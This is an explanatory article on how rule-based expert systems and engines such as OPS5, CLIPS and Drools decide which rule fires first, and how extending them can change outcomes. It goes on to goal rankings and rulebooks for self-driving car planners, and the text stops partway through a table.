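# Priority among rules in expert systems, and what goes wrong when the systems are extended

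## What a rule-based expert system is and what priority means in it

An expert system is a computer program that solves the kind of problem people usually take to a specialist, such as identifying an infection or working out which parts a large computer needs. In a rule-based expert system, the specialist's knowledge is written as if-then rules. Each rule pairs conditions with actions, as in "if the pressure in a storage tank is above 8 bar, then open the vent." The program tests the conditions against a store of current facts. If they hold, it carries out the actions, which change those facts or give a conclusion. Much of the older literature calls such programs production systems.

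Two early examples come up often. MYCIN, built by researchers at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. Davis and King explain in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* that it stored each fact with a number between -1 and 1 for how strongly the evidence supported it. The fact "organism 1 is E. coli", for example, might have the number 0.8. R1, better known as XCON, processed customers' orders for the VAX-11/780, a computer made by DEC. It added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how everything fitted together. McDermott (1980), who designed it, reports in *R1* that it had 772 rules in June 1980 and that DEC's manufacturing organisation was using it regularly by then.

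When a system has hundreds of rules, several will often apply at once, and something has to decide which prevails. This is usually called priority, but the word has at least three meanings, and a rule set that looks correct under one can do the wrong thing under another.

### Matching, selecting, firing

The store of current facts has the name working memory. All rules read it and all rules may change it. A third component, the engine (or interpreter), applies the rules to the facts by repeating a short cycle, which Forgy (1981), in *OPS5 User's Manual*, sets out for OPS5, a rule language from Carnegie-Mellon University:

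1. Match. The engine compares the conditions of every rule with working memory and collects every combination of a rule with facts that satisfy it. If three tanks stand above 8 bar, the vent rule contributes three matches. The whole collection is the conflict set.
2. Select. The engine picks one match from the conflict set. This step is conflict resolution. One common method uses salience, a number that the author attaches to a rule; matches of rules with higher numbers go first.
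3. Fire. The engine carries out the actions of the selected match, one after another, and goes back to matching.

The run ends when the conflict set has nothing left to fire.

Because the engine matches rules against the facts again after each firing, firing one rule can make another match or stop it from matching. Hauskrecht's lecture slides, *Production systems*, give a very small example in which the facts A, B, C and E all hold. One rule adds D whenever A, B and C hold, and another deletes A whenever A, B and E hold. If the first rule fires first, D enters working memory and the second rule can still fire afterwards. If the second fires first, A is deleted, the first rule no longer matches, and D may never appear.

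In a pure rule system, rules affect one another only through working memory. Davis and King point out that no rule calls another by name, as procedures do in an ordinary program. Instead, a rule changes working memory, and any rule in the system may respond to the change. They credit this arrangement with making rules modular, but they also call it the most significant reason why a rule system's behaviour is hard to analyse. Even for simple tasks, a reader may not be able to tell from the rules what the system will do.

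### Forward and backward chaining

The cycle just described is called forward chaining, and it runs from facts to consequences. A reading arrives, a rule fires and adds a fact, the new fact completes the conditions of another rule, and so on. Backward chaining starts from a question or goal. To settle whether the vent should open, a backward-chaining engine looks for rules whose actions would open it, finds the pressure rule, and then tries to determine whether that rule's condition is met, which requires the pressure to be above 8 bar. It continues this way until it reaches facts that are already in working memory or that a user can supply.

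The direction in which rules are applied depends more on the engine than on the rules. Davis and King show this with a five-line grammar. An engine that begins with a start symbol and matches the left-hand sides of the lines generates strings of the language, while one that matches the right-hand sides recognises strings it is given.

*A Knowledge-Based Expert Systems Primer and Catalog* (Hillyer, 1985) describes when to use each kind of chaining. Builders tend to choose backward chaining for diagnosis and classification, where there are few possible answers and the engine can check each against the data. Forward chaining suits systems that have very many possible end states, and systems that must respond to outside input or run indefinitely. Some systems mix the two. A tank controller belongs to the group that must respond to outside input or run indefinitely, so what follows assumes forward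 chaining.

### Refraction

After the pressure rule fires, the pressure is still 9 bar, at least for the moment. The rule's condition still holds and its match is still in the conflict set, so with only the mechanisms described so far, the engine could keep choosing it forever. Early systems did fall into such loops, according to Forgy. The remedy, called refraction, is to prevent the engine from firing a match again on the same facts.

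*RIF Production Rule Dialect* (de Sainte Marie, Hallmark and Paschke, 2012), a standard for exchanging rules between different engines, gives a checkout example that involves both priority and refraction. A "Silver" customer has $2,000 in his cart. The Gold rule, with priority 10, promotes Silver customers whose carts are worth at least $2,000. The discount rule, with no stated priority, takes 5% off for Silver and Gold customers. Both rules match, but the Gold rule fires first because of its priority, and the customer becomes Gold. The discount rule then fires and reduces the cart to $1,900. It still matches because the customer is still Gold, but refraction removes the match and the run stops. If the discount rule had fired first, the cart would have fallen below $2,000 and the customer would not have been promoted.

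In OPS5 every fact carries a time tag, a number that records when a rule or a user created or last changed it. Under Forgy's definition of "the same facts", two matches are the same if they involve the same rule and facts with the same time tags, and the match never left the conflict set between them. A fresh pressure reading therefore counts as a new fact even if it again shows 9 bar, and the pressure rule may fire on it. A rule with a negative condition ("and there is no such-and-such") may also fire a second time on unchanged facts if a blocking fact arrives and later disappears, because the match leaves the conflict set and then returns.

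A change that looks harmless can also expose a gap in the definition. Suppose someone changes the discount rule in an OPS5 version of the system so that it applies only to carts worth more than $100. The rule now tests the cart as well as the customer. Each discount changes the cart and gives it a new time tag, so the engine treats it as a new match. The rule fires 59 times, and the customer pays about $97 for $2,000 worth of goods. Before the change, refraction was enough to stop the rule because its conditions mentioned only the customer.

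### Why people keep adding rules

Changes like that one are routine. Hillyer observes that experts do not hold their knowledge as a list of explicit rules, so builders cannot interview a specialist once and then write a competent system. They start with a small trial version, show the specialist its mistakes, and correct and enlarge the rule set from there. He calls this incremental growth "a practical necessity".

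R1 was built this way. McDermott spent five or six days being tutored in VAX configuration, read the manuals, and wrote a first version that could handle the simplest orders but made many mistakes on harder ones. For the next four months he showed its output to experts. When one of them objected to part of a configuration, he looked for the rule responsible, asked what was wrong with its conditions, and either modified the rule or split it into two rules for situations the old one had not distinguished. The system's domain knowledge almost tripled this way. A formal trial on 50 orders in late 1979 still turned up 12 errors in the rules.

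Extension here means adding rules, conditions, goals or priorities to a working rule set. It would be simple if new rules never disturbed old ones. Hillyer calls this property additivity and warns that it "can be elusive" in systems whose rules depend on carefully arranged interactions. Forgy was more hopeful. He held that OPS5 makes it easy to add rules that fire at the right time, because it does not fire a rule twice on the same match and gives priority to the newest facts and to rules with more specific conditions. Covrigaru and Kieras (1987) blamed such conventions, conflict resolution and refraction, for making it difficult to predict or control when a given rule will fire.

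Both claims can be true, since a selection method that usually places a new rule well may still leave the rule's author unable to say where it went. Davis and King identify one way this happens. In an ordered rule set, a later rule may be correct only because earlier rules have already handled certain cases. The later rule's text often doesn't mention this dependency, which Davis and King call implicit context, so a person who inserts or moves a rule above it gets no warning.

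### Three senses of priority

In the checkout example, priority meant the order in which rules fire, which is all that salience controls. The Gold rule had higher priority than the discount rule, but both took effect because the Gold rule changed the customer's status and the discount rule changed the cart.

In a second sense, called override, priority determines which conclusion stands when rules disagree. The clearest cases come from law. A newer statute usually prevails over an older one, and a statute from a higher authority over one from a lower authority, regardless of which the judge reads first. When these two principles conflict, the one based on authority takes precedence. *Expressing Preferences in Default Logic* (Delgrande and Schaub, 2002) uses this as an example of preferences among preferences.

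Override also differs from firing order when the winning rule cannot be applied. Suppose that animals normally walk, birds normally fly, and penguins normally swim. If a particular penguin is afraid of water, Delgrande and Schaub note, we do not want a program to move down the list and conclude that it flies. They treat such cases, where a rule about a narrower category displaces one about a wider category, as distinct from preference proper. An engine that simply went through the rules in order would reach the flying rule next.

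The third sense is a ranking of outcomes: which goal the designers would give up first if they could not have everything. It is about results in the world, and it need not match any order in which rules run. Delgrande and Schaub draw this line between what they call prescriptive and descriptive preference, while cautioning that it is not cut and dried. Their example, with plain words in place of their letters, has three rules of thumb, from most to least preferred:

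- If the plant has power, the pump is normally running.
- The pump is normally not running.
- The plant normally has power.

Nothing else is known. Someone who treats the ranking as an order of application tries the first rule, finds no information about power, and moves on to the second and third rules, concluding that the pump is idle and the plant has power. Someone who treats it as a ranking of outcomes wants the most preferred rule to take effect if possible. They apply the third rule first to establish that there is power, then apply the first rule and conclude that the pump is running.

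Delgrande and Schaub prefer the first reading because an engine can follow it step by step and it forces designers to say what should apply before what, whereas a ranking of outcomes may be no more than a "wish list". On their view, whoever wrote the ranking in the example made the mistake, since the rule about power has to come before the rule that needs its result. That seems right to me as a point about writing rules, but designers do rank outcomes, and the pump example shows that they cannot just copy such a ranking into the salience numbers, because a rule of little importance in itself may have to run early if an important one depends on it.

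### The tank

All three senses are present in a storage tank with one vent. The designers have two goals. They want to prevent the tank from bursting, and they want to keep toxic vapour inside. They rank burst prevention above containment. Two rules carry this out:

- R1-tank (salience 30): if the pressure is above 8 bar, set the vent command to open.
- R2-tank (salience 20): if the vapour is toxic, set the vent command to closed.

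Pressure, vapour and vent command are three separate facts in working memory. (R1-tank is unrelated to DEC's R1.) The priorities look right because the rule that serves the more important goal has the higher number.

Suppose the pressure reaches 9 bar while the vapour is toxic. Both rules match. R1-tank fires first because it has the higher salience, and it sets the command to open. The engine then matches the rules again. R2-tank tests only the vapour, which is still toxic, so its match remains in the conflict set. It fires and changes the command to closed. R1-tank cannot fire again, because the pressure fact has not changed and refraction prevents a rule from firing twice on the same facts. The run ends with the vent closed and the tank at 9 bar.

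The engine followed the salience values correctly and fired R1-tank before R2-tank. Both rules write to the same fact, so R2-tank's later value overwrote R1-tank's. R2-tank therefore had priority in the sense of override, and the outcome is the one the designers ranked lower.

The repair is an extra condition in both rules:

- R1-tank (salience 30): if the pressure is above 8 bar and there is no vent command yet, set the vent command to open.
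- R2-tank (salience 20): if the vapour is toxic and there is no vent command yet, set the vent command to closed.

At 9 bar with toxic vapour, both rules match at the start, as before, and R1-tank fires first. This time its action makes R2-tank's new condition false. An engine drops a waiting match once its conditions stop holding, so R2-tank leaves the conflict set without firing and the vent opens. The introductory notes *about clips* describe how CLIPS, another rule language, removes such matches from its list of waiting matches, called the agenda. The rule that fires first now overrides the other, so the salience numbers are consistent with the designers' ranking.

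Swapping the two numbers would also have opened the vent, because R1-tank would then have written last. But the more important rule would have the lower number, and anyone who later added a vent rule would have to know that lower-numbered rules override higher-numbered ones.

The repaired rules work only if the program that feeds the engine deletes the previous vent command and enters both new readings before each run. Suppose the pressure is 7 bar and the vapour is toxic, so R2-tank closes the vent, and the pressure then climbs to 9 bar. If the old command is still in working memory, R1-tank cannot fire. Once the new readings are entered, refraction does not block either rule, because both match on new facts.

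## Choosing how the system decides which rule fires first

For the tank, the designers chose which rule goes first by writing down two numbers. In a system with several hundred rules, each new rule needs a place among all the others, and engine designers have devised several ways to assign it. Most engines combine them. They apply one test to the conflict set and, if several matches pass, apply a second test to those. KnowledgeWorks, a rule system from the company LispWorks, lets programmers assemble their own sequence of tests, and its manual gives the example of priority followed by recency. The engine first keeps only the matches whose rules have the highest priority number. Of those, it then keeps only the matches that arose in the same cycle as the newest one. If two or more are left, the manual does not specify which of them fires.

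In a 1978 chapter, *Production System Conflict Resolution Strategies*, McDermott and Forgy set out two criteria for a good sequence, sensitivity and stability. They had in mind systems to which people would keep adding rules. A sensitive system responds promptly when working memory changes, for instance when the pressure jumps while the engine is halfway through a routine report. A stable system continues a line of work it has started. The criteria conflict, since an engine that switches tasks for each new fact will finish very little, and one that always finishes what it started may open the vent too late.

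### Textual order

The simplest method is to go down the list of rules and fire the first one that matches. The order on the page is then the order of priority, so this method suits a short list that one person can read from top to bottom, such as a table of delivery charges with a catch-all at the end.

Developers of large systems can come to depend on a firing order that nobody chose. In 2014 a team tried to move its rules from version 5.6 to version 6 of Drools, an open-source rule engine written in Java, and the system became much slower. In *Conflict resolution strategy*, a thread on the Drools mailing list, mikerod (2014) traced the problem to the order in which the engine loaded the rules. Mark Proctor, who led the Drools project, replied that version 5 had fired rules of equal salience in an arbitrary order, which had happened to suit the team's rules (quoted by Borris, 2014, in the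 same thread). He added that nobody could have counted on this order staying the same between computers, let alone between versions.

Version 6 made it official that rules higher up in a file fire first. The engine also keeps that order when someone adds rules later, which version 5 did not. When Borris asked about rules in several files, Proctor replied that the files interleave, so with two files, two rules have load order 1, two have load order 2, and so on. Inserting a rule at the top of one file therefore moves the rest of that file down one place relative to the other. Proctor advised putting each file in its own agenda group, a mechanism described below.

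Relying on file order can also cause errors when Drools runs rules in parallel. Its parallel mode does not support salience, so the compiler normally detects salience and switches back to running rules one at a time. But according to Apache KIE's current manual, *Drools rule engine*, the compiler may fail to detect that rules rely on their order in the file, and the engine may then evaluate them incorrectly.

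### Salience

Salience sets a rule's priority by a number instead of by the rule's position in the text. In Drools, the number is an integer that can be negative and defaults to zero.

A priority number is sometimes necessary, as in the checkout example. Hallmark's *Conflict resolution* contains a small test case for the RIF standard in which one rule deletes a value that a second, higher-priority rule needs. Without the priorities, an engine might delete the value before the second rule could use it.

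In an example from the Drools manual, the salience values matter less than they appear to because the rules' conditions already put them in order. RuleB, with salience 100, fires on a fact whose field is false and sets the field to true. RuleA, with salience 95, fires on a fact whose field is true. A fact that starts out false must therefore go through RuleB before RuleA can match it, whatever their salience values. The values would matter only if there were several facts and the rule writer wanted RuleB to finish with all of them before RuleA fired.

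Salience works well when an author knows that a rule, such as an alarm or a clean-up step, should fire before or after all the others. It is harder to use in the middle of the range, because each number matters only relative to the others. An author who gives a new rule a salience of 25 puts it above every rule numbered 24 or lower, including rules in parts of the system the author has never read. If a new rule belongs between 20 and 21, someone has to renumber existing rules. If the author forgets to set a number, the rule gets zero, which may be near the bottom in one system and near the top in another.

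### Specificity

An engine that uses specificity calculates each rule's rank from its conditions. In CLIPS, a rule gets one point for each comparison with a constant or with a variable that already has a value, and one for each function call in a test. "And", "or" and "not" don't count, but the calls inside them do. *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, a chapter of the CLIPS manual, gives the example of a rule that matches an item with three values. The first and third must be equal, and the first must be a number, be less than 100, and exceed the second by more than 10. The rule gets five points: one for the constant "item", one for the repeated value, one for the check that it is a number, and two for the size comparisons. The addition of 10 doesn't count because it is a call inside another call.

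Firing the rule with more conditions first works well for special cases. If a system has a general rule about infections and someone adds a narrower one about infections in newborns, the narrower rule usually has more conditions and fires first. Its author doesn't need to look up a priority number or find the right place in the file. As in the tank example, though, the rule that fires first prevails only if it also removes the other rule's match.

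The score is only a rough guide to how narrow a rule is. "The pressure is above 8 bar and above 5 bar" scores higher than "the pressure is above 8 bar", but both hold in the same situations. A rule that applies only when the vapour is phosgene may score lower than one that applies whenever the pressure is above 1 bar and the temperature is above freezing. Engines also score rules differently. KnowledgeWorks gives a point for every repeated use of a variable, every test written in Lisp and every expression that takes a data structure apart, so rules moved from CLIPS to KnowledgeWorks might fire in a different order.

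The main danger in extending a system is that correcting a rule also raises its priority. Suppose a rule fires too often and its author adds a condition to restrain it. The added condition raises the rule's score, so when the rule does match, it goes ahead of rules it used to follow, even if they have nothing to do with the correction.

### Recency

Recency favors matches that use the newest facts. The University of Texas course notes *Conflict Resolution* describe this in OPS5 as a depth-first bias. After a rule fires and adds a fact, rules that use that fact fire next, and the engine follows the chain to its end before returning to older matches. When new facts come only from the engine's own work, this gives the stability that McDermott and Forgy wanted. Recency also gives sensitivity to outside readings, because matches on a new reading go to the front. Those matches interrupt the work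 under way, and if readings arrive fast enough, the older work may never resume.

The default strategy in CLIPS, called depth, is a simple form of recency. It places each new match above all waiting matches of equal salience. Suppose one fact makes rules 1 and 2 match, and a later fact makes rules 3 and 4 match. Depth fires rules 3 and 4 first, while the opposite strategy, breadth, fires rules 1 and 2 first. Neither strategy settles the order within a pair, because both rules matched at the same moment.

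The order in which facts arrive can therefore change the outcome. If the two tank rules had equal salience, the depth strategy would fire the rule whose reading arrived last, so swapping two lines in the program that enters the readings could close the vent at 9 bar.

A new rule can have the same kind of effect. Suppose someone extends an OPS5 system with a rule that rounds temperature readings to the nearest degree. The rounded readings get new time tags, so every rule that uses the temperature moves up in the firing order, even though those rules themselves have not changed.

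### LEX and MEA

OPS5 offers two fuller strategies, LEX (for "lexicographic") and MEA (for "means-ends analysis"). Both apply refraction first and both compare time tags. Take a conflict set with two matches, where the tags are in the order of the rule's conditions:

- Match A uses facts with tags 7, 3, 2.
- Match B uses facts with tags 4, 7.

LEX sorts each list from newest to oldest, regardless of the order of the conditions. This gives 7, 3, 2 for A and 7, 4 for B. It then compares the lists place by place. Both have 7 in first place because both matches use that fact. In second place, B's 4 is higher than A's 3, so LEX picks B.

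MEA first compares the tags of the facts that satisfy each rule's first condition. The tag is 7 for A and 4 for B, so MEA picks A. MEA would go on to LEX only if the two tags were equal.

MEA has its extra step because programmers can use the first condition of every rule to name the rule's task. When a rule creates a subtask, the subtask becomes the newest task fact, so its rules fire first until it is finished. The engine then returns to the parent task. A rule for an older task cannot fire before the subtask's rules just because one of its other facts is new. MEA is therefore more stable than LEX, which lets any new fact bring a rule forward.

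Small edits to the two rules can change the winner. Swapping rule B's two conditions, so that its tags read 7, 4, doesn't change what the rule means. But under MEA the first tags are now equal, so the engine falls back on LEX and B wins. Adding a condition to rule A makes it harder to satisfy, but can also move it ahead of B. If a fact with tag 5 satisfies the new condition, A's sorted list becomes 7, 5, 3, 2, and A now wins under LEX because 5 beats 4.

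In CLIPS, adding a negative condition to a rule can also move it ahead of another rule. According to CLIPS's *LEX Strategy*, its version of LEX, unlike OPS5's, gives every negative condition a pseudo time tag that is older than that of any real fact. Two of the six matches in the manual's example use the same three facts, and the one that also has a negative condition ranks ahead of the other because its list of time tags is longer. CLIPS's *MEA Strategy* ranks the same six matches by MEA, and the match that was first under LEX comes third.

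CLIPS and KnowledgeWorks are both meant to reproduce OPS5's LEX, but their manuals give different rules for when one list runs out before the other. Given the lists 7, 4 and 7, 4, 2, CLIPS ranks the longer one first and KnowledgeWorks the shorter. At most one of these can match OPS5, so anyone who moves rules between the two engines should test this case.

### Control facts

With the mechanisms so far, every rule is a candidate in every cycle. Another approach is to switch groups of rules on and off. One way to do this without special support from the engine is to add a control fact, which *CLIPS Tutorial 5* defines as one whose only purpose is to direct the program's operation. For the tank, it might be "phase: check sensors", followed by "phase: set vent" and "phase: report". Each rule names its phase in a condition, and when a phase has no work left, another rule replaces the control fact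 with the next one. R1 divided the configuration of a computer into subtasks in much the same way.

Control facts suit work that divides naturally into phases. Someone adding a rule has to know which phase it belongs to, but doesn't have to compare it with rules in other phases. However, mistakes tend to produce no error message. A rule that lacks the phase condition may fire in any phase. If a rule moves the system to the next phase too early, matches still waiting to fire no longer meet their phase condition and drop out of the conflict set. Anyone who inserts a phase between two others must also edit the rule that led from the first to the second.

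Le and Homeier, in *Portable Inference Engine*, object that this approach puts knowledge about control in the wrong place. If an expert's rule of thumb is to try the most strongly supported hypothesis first, and the engine has no such strategy, the programmer has to write it into the rules. The rules become harder to read, and the engine needs several cycles to make a choice that it could have made in one. They designed an extension of CLIPS in which programmers divide rules into modules and can write a conflict resolution strategy in C for each module. At any time the engine considers only the modules that serve the current goal. The system was still being built when they described it, and their graph comparing its speed with that of CLIPS shows predictions, not measurements.

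### Agenda groups

Many engines have since built in a way to switch between groups of rules. In Drools, an author can assign a rule to an agenda group. One group at a time has the focus, and its matches fire before those of any other group. Rules that aren't assigned to a group belong to one called MAIN.

The engine keeps the groups on a stack. Setting the focus puts a group on top, and when that group has nothing left to fire, the engine removes it and continues with the one underneath. A program therefore has to set the focus on the groups in the reverse of the order in which they should fire. In the manual's banking example, the "calculation" rules must update each balance before the "report" rules print it, so the program sets the focus on "report" first and on "calculation" second. The order is easy to get wrong, and an earlier edition of the manual explained it backwards until a reader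 filed Drools' *Agenda order documentation backwards?* and the project corrected it.

CLIPS modules are the counterpart of agenda groups in Drools. According to the CLIPS manual, each module has its own agenda, and a focus stack determines which agenda the engine works through. Drools also has ruleflow groups, for which a separate flow definition sets the order. Packt's *Drools Agenda* explains that these resemble agenda groups, except that the engine does not stack them.

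Agenda groups suit the same staged work as control facts, with fewer conditions to write. Extending the system can disrupt this order in two main ways. If an author forgets to give a rule its group label, the rule goes into MAIN and may run after the stage that needed its result. If an author gives a rule the "auto-focus" attribute, a match of that rule gives the focus to its entire group, including rules the author did not intend to bring forward.

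Drools has another kind of group with a similar name, the activation group. When one rule in an activation group fires, the engine removes the waiting matches of all the others. If the two tank rules had been in such a group, the first to fire would have cancelled the other, with no need for a condition about the vent command.

### Meta-rules

A meta-rule is a rule about which rules to try. MYCIN chained backward, so to answer a question it collected all the rules that could help and then worked through the list. Randall Davis, who worked on the project, added meta-rules that could reorder or shorten the list before MYCIN started on it. One, for patients with a pelvic abscess, gives modest support (0.4 on MYCIN's scale) for trying rules that mention enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, before rules that mention gram-positive rods. When a culture comes from a part of the body that is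 not sterile, another meta-rule discards all rules that depend on an earlier organism being the same as the present one.

These meta-rules select other rules by what those rules mention, never by name. If someone writes a new rule about enterobacteriaceae, the first meta-rule covers it immediately, and nobody has to assign it a number or a group. This is very convenient in a growing system, but it is also risky, because whoever writes the new rule may not know that the meta-rule exists. The second meta-rule could then prevent a correct new rule from ever being tried for certain patients.

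Meta-rules have also attracted developers of forward-chaining engines. JBoss' *Goodbye Conflict Resolution Strategy, Hello Rule Dependency Meta Rules* (2010) proposed using them in Drools in place of a conflict resolution strategy. Proctor later explained this direction by calling conflict resolution strategies "magic", because a person who reads only the rules cannot tell how they will behave, and because someone can change the strategy without the rules' author finding out. He wanted everything that affects execution to be visible in the rules, and pointed to Drools' experimental declarative agenda, which lets some rules control whether others may fire.

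### What CLIPS and Drools do today

CLIPS determines a new match's place on the agenda in three steps:

1. Salience. The match goes above all matches of lower salience and below all those of higher salience.
2. Strategy. Among matches of equal salience, the current strategy decides. There are seven: depth, breadth, simplicity, complexity, LEX, MEA and random. Complexity prefers rules with higher specificity scores and simplicity prefers rules with lower ones. Random assigns each match a number, which it keeps so that the same order can return later.
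3. Arbitrary order. If one change to the facts produces several matches and the first two steps cannot separate them, CLIPS orders them in a way that depends on how the engine is built.

The manual warns against relying on the third step. The order of the rule definitions may influence it, but only by accident, and a new version of CLIPS could change it. The manual also distinguishes an arbitrary order from a random one. A random order would vary between runs, so testers would have a good chance of discovering that a program depended on it, whereas an arbitrary order may stay the same through years of testing and then change with an upgrade, as happened to the Drools team. Running a CLIPS program several times under the random strategy is an easy way to look for such dependence among rules of equal salience.

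The latest version, CLIPS 6.4.2, appeared on 27 January 2025. In *CLIPS Rule Based Programming Language / News*, Riley (2025) lists new functions and improved text handling, but nothing about conflict resolution. The CLIPS home page, *A Tool for Building Expert Systems*, still offers the 6.4.2 guides as the newest.

According to Red Hat's *Default Conflict Resolution Strategies*, Drools 5 ranked matches by salience, then preferred those from the most recent change to working memory, and fired the rest in an arbitrary order. Since version 6, Drools has used load order instead of an arbitrary order. It also delays most of its matching by putting rules that may be ready to fire in a queue, sorted by salience, and working out the matches of one rule at a time. ILOG JRules, a commercial engine, used a sequence similar to that of Drools 5, applying refraction, then priority, then recency, according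 to Bonnard's *Conflict Resolution Strategies*.

In its optional sequential mode, Drools sorts the rules by salience and position, then goes through them once and ignores any changes they make to working memory. This can be faster, but a rule can no longer stop a later one by changing a fact. In the tank example, R2-tank would fire even after R1-tank had issued a vent command. Because this setting changes what a rule set means, anyone who takes over a Drools system should check it before reading the rules.

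Drools 10.2.0, released on 29 March 2026, was still the newest version in the release record of Apache (2026) that July. Apache KIE announced that it fixed "critical issues with activation groups and agenda groups". One fix followed a report by dcmaf that a rule had fired although another rule in its activation group should have cancelled it. The test case also involved agenda groups and a fact that one of the rules kept updating. Apache KIE's full list of changes, *apache/incubator-kie-drools 10.2.0*, includes a second fix for activation groups, which had stopped working after a rule fired once, and others for agenda groups with auto-focus. People who rely on an activation group to stop two contradictory rules from both firing have good reason to upgrade, and to write a test for the case in which both rules match.

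### How much to rely on salience

Manuals for these engines tend to describe salience and then discourage people from using much of it. The CLIPS user's guide argues that someone who dictates the order of everything with salience should have written the program in Ada, C or Pascal instead of using an expert system. Rules in a rule engine are meant to respond to whatever facts turn up. A programmer who numbers the rules so that they run in a fixed sequence has written an ordinary program, in a language that makes the sequence hard to see. Red Hat more mildly advises programmers not to count on any particular order, and to write rules without worrying about the flow from one to the next.

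Salience also sets the order of rules without showing the reason for it, so the next author cannot tell whether a 30 protects against an explosion or was just chosen to be higher than the 20 already there. Borris reported removing "a whole bunch of salience mess" after reading Proctor's explanation of load order, and was pleased with the result. That is only one user's report, and in a sense Borris exchanged one ordering for another, since the rules now depend on their positions in a file. Proctor argued that people find the order of a page easier to follow than a set of numbers.

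Even the critics accept that some sequencing is unavoidable. Red Hat follows its advice with a list of mechanisms for cases where a flow is needed. Clara's *Conflict Resolution and Salience*, documentation for a rule engine in the Clojure language, gives two reasons why order can matter. Rules may have side effects outside working memory, such as sending a message, that the engine cannot undo. Order also affects speed. If a rule draws on the results of many others, firing it last takes less work than firing it early and revising its conclusion each time another result comes in. Clara withdraws conclusions whose grounds have disappeared, so a poor order wastes time without changing the answer. *about clips* also suggests giving output rules a high salience so that the program prints each value as soon as it is ready.

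Apart from the side effects, the uses of salience that Clara and *about clips* recommend affect when something happens or how long it takes. A wrong number there would make the program slow or make it print late. Salience is much riskier in Hallmark's test case and in the tank, where a wrong number gives a wrong result. In such cases it is usually better to state the dependency in the rules' conditions, where the next author will see it. For example, R2-tank could require that the pressure is not above 8 bar, so that the order of the two rules would no longer matter. The drawback is that conditions accumulate as more rules compete for the vent, which is one reason some rule languages let authors state directly that one rule overrides another.

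### Placing a rule and predicting where it will go

Mechanisms for ordering rules differ in how much of the rule set an author must read to place a new rule, and how much anyone must read later to predict whether it will fire before another. A mechanism that reduces one often increases the other. Salience values are easy to compare, but choosing a new one requires knowing all the others. Recency requires no choice from the author, but predicting which rule will fire first can require reading the whole rule set, because any rule may have written the newest fact.

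| Mechanism | What decides | To place a new rule, its author must read | To predict which of two matching rules fires first, one must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual order | Position in the file, or load order | The whole set | The pair, or the whole set if there are several files |
| Salience | A number on each rule | The whole set | The pair |
| Specificity | A count of each rule's tests | One rule | The pair |
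| Recency | How new the matching facts are | One rule | The whole set, because any rule may change a fact |
| LEX | All time tags, sorted from newest to oldest | One rule | The whole set |
| MEA | The time tag for the first condition, then LEX | One rule, if the first condition names its task | The whole set |
| Control facts | The phase named in the conditions | One rule and the list of phases | The pair and every rule that changes the phase |
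| Agenda groups | Which group has the focus | One rule and the list of groups | The pair and everything that sets the focus |
| Meta-rules | Rules about the content of other rules | One rule | The pair and all the meta-rules |

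## Ranking goals and placing a new goal in the ranking

Salience, recency and the other mechanisms determine which rule fires first, but designers also have to rank their goals. This was easy for the tank, which had only two. With more goals, designers need to state exactly what the ranking means, and anyone who adds a goal needs to know which earlier decisions the new goal can overturn.

A rule engine of the kind described so far never compares outcomes, so it cannot use such a ranking. Its designers use the ranking themselves, to decide what the rules should do in each situation and later to judge what the rules did. Other kinds of program use a ranking directly. For example, the planner in a self-driving car can generate many possible paths, predict the outcome of each, and choose the one that ranks best. People who build such planners have worked out in detail what happens when someone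 adds a goal.

### Strict ranking

Under a strict ranking, a goal affects the choice only between options that tie on every higher goal. The usual Olympic medal table works this way. A country with one gold medal ranks above a country with forty silvers and no golds, because silvers matter only between countries with the same number of golds. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter, then the second, and so on.

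A common alternative to a strict ranking is a weighted sum, in which the designers give each goal a weight and add up the weighted results. Enough silver medals then outweigh a gold. For the tank, the designers would have to decide how much escaped vapour is as bad as a given risk of bursting. A strict ranking doesn't require that number, and it ensures that small gains on lower goals never add up to outweigh a loss on a higher one. The drawback is that even a tiny loss on a higher goal outweighs any gain on the lower ones.

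### Rulebooks

A strict ranking must also place every goal above or below every other, but designers often cannot say how two of their goals compare. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed a looser structure called a rulebook, which they used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. A rulebook consists of a set of violation measures and a priority relation among them.

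A violation measure assigns a number to each possible outcome. Zero means the outcome fully satisfies the goal, and higher numbers mean worse violations. For a car, an outcome covers everything that happens on the road, including the movements of everyone else. Censi and colleagues call these measures "rules", but they have no conditions or actions, so "goals" is less likely to confuse readers who also work with if-then rules. A goal may come from traffic law, but it may also concern comfort or travel time.

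The priority relation is what mathematicians call a preorder. Every goal ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. This allows three relations between two goals, and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives an example of each:

- One goal ranks strictly higher, as avoiding collisions does over using turn signals correctly.
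- The two rank equal, such as staying within the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane.
- The two are unranked, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals.

These two parts of the rulebook determine an order on outcomes. Let r(x) be the degree to which outcome x violates goal r. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every goal r with r(x) > r(y), some goal r′ ranked strictly higher than r has r′(x) < r′(y). That is, x can do worse than y on a goal only if it does better on a more important one. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is strictly better.

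Censi and colleagues prove that this order never runs in a circle, such as A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, and that two outcomes are equal only if they have the same number on every goal. When the goals form a complete order from top to bottom, the definition gives exactly the strict ranking described above. It doesn't forbid any outcome outright, because a car that can only choose between bad collisions still has to choose, so the rulebook has to order those too.

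Two goals of equal rank cannot make up for each other, because under the definition only a higher goal can make up for a loss. If one outcome is better on the first goal and worse on the second, and the outcomes do not differ on any higher goal, then neither is better overall. Designers may merge goals of equal rank into one, for example by adding them with weights, and only then can a gain on one make up for a loss on the other. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes weighted sums as the case in which all goals have equal rank, but equal rank without merging does not allow this trade-off. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car had to change lanes near an intersection, and one merged goal covered both late lane changes and sharp turning. The path the car planned depended on the weight given to sharp turning.

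### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car that comes up behind an obstacle and has four possible paths. Path a leaves it stuck there. Path b squeezes past inside the lane, closer to the obstacle than a set minimum distance. Paths c and d cross the lane boundary and leave enough room, and d is the longer of the two. The example has four goals, three of which are yes-or-no measures for simplicity:

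| Goal | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage: do not end up stuck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
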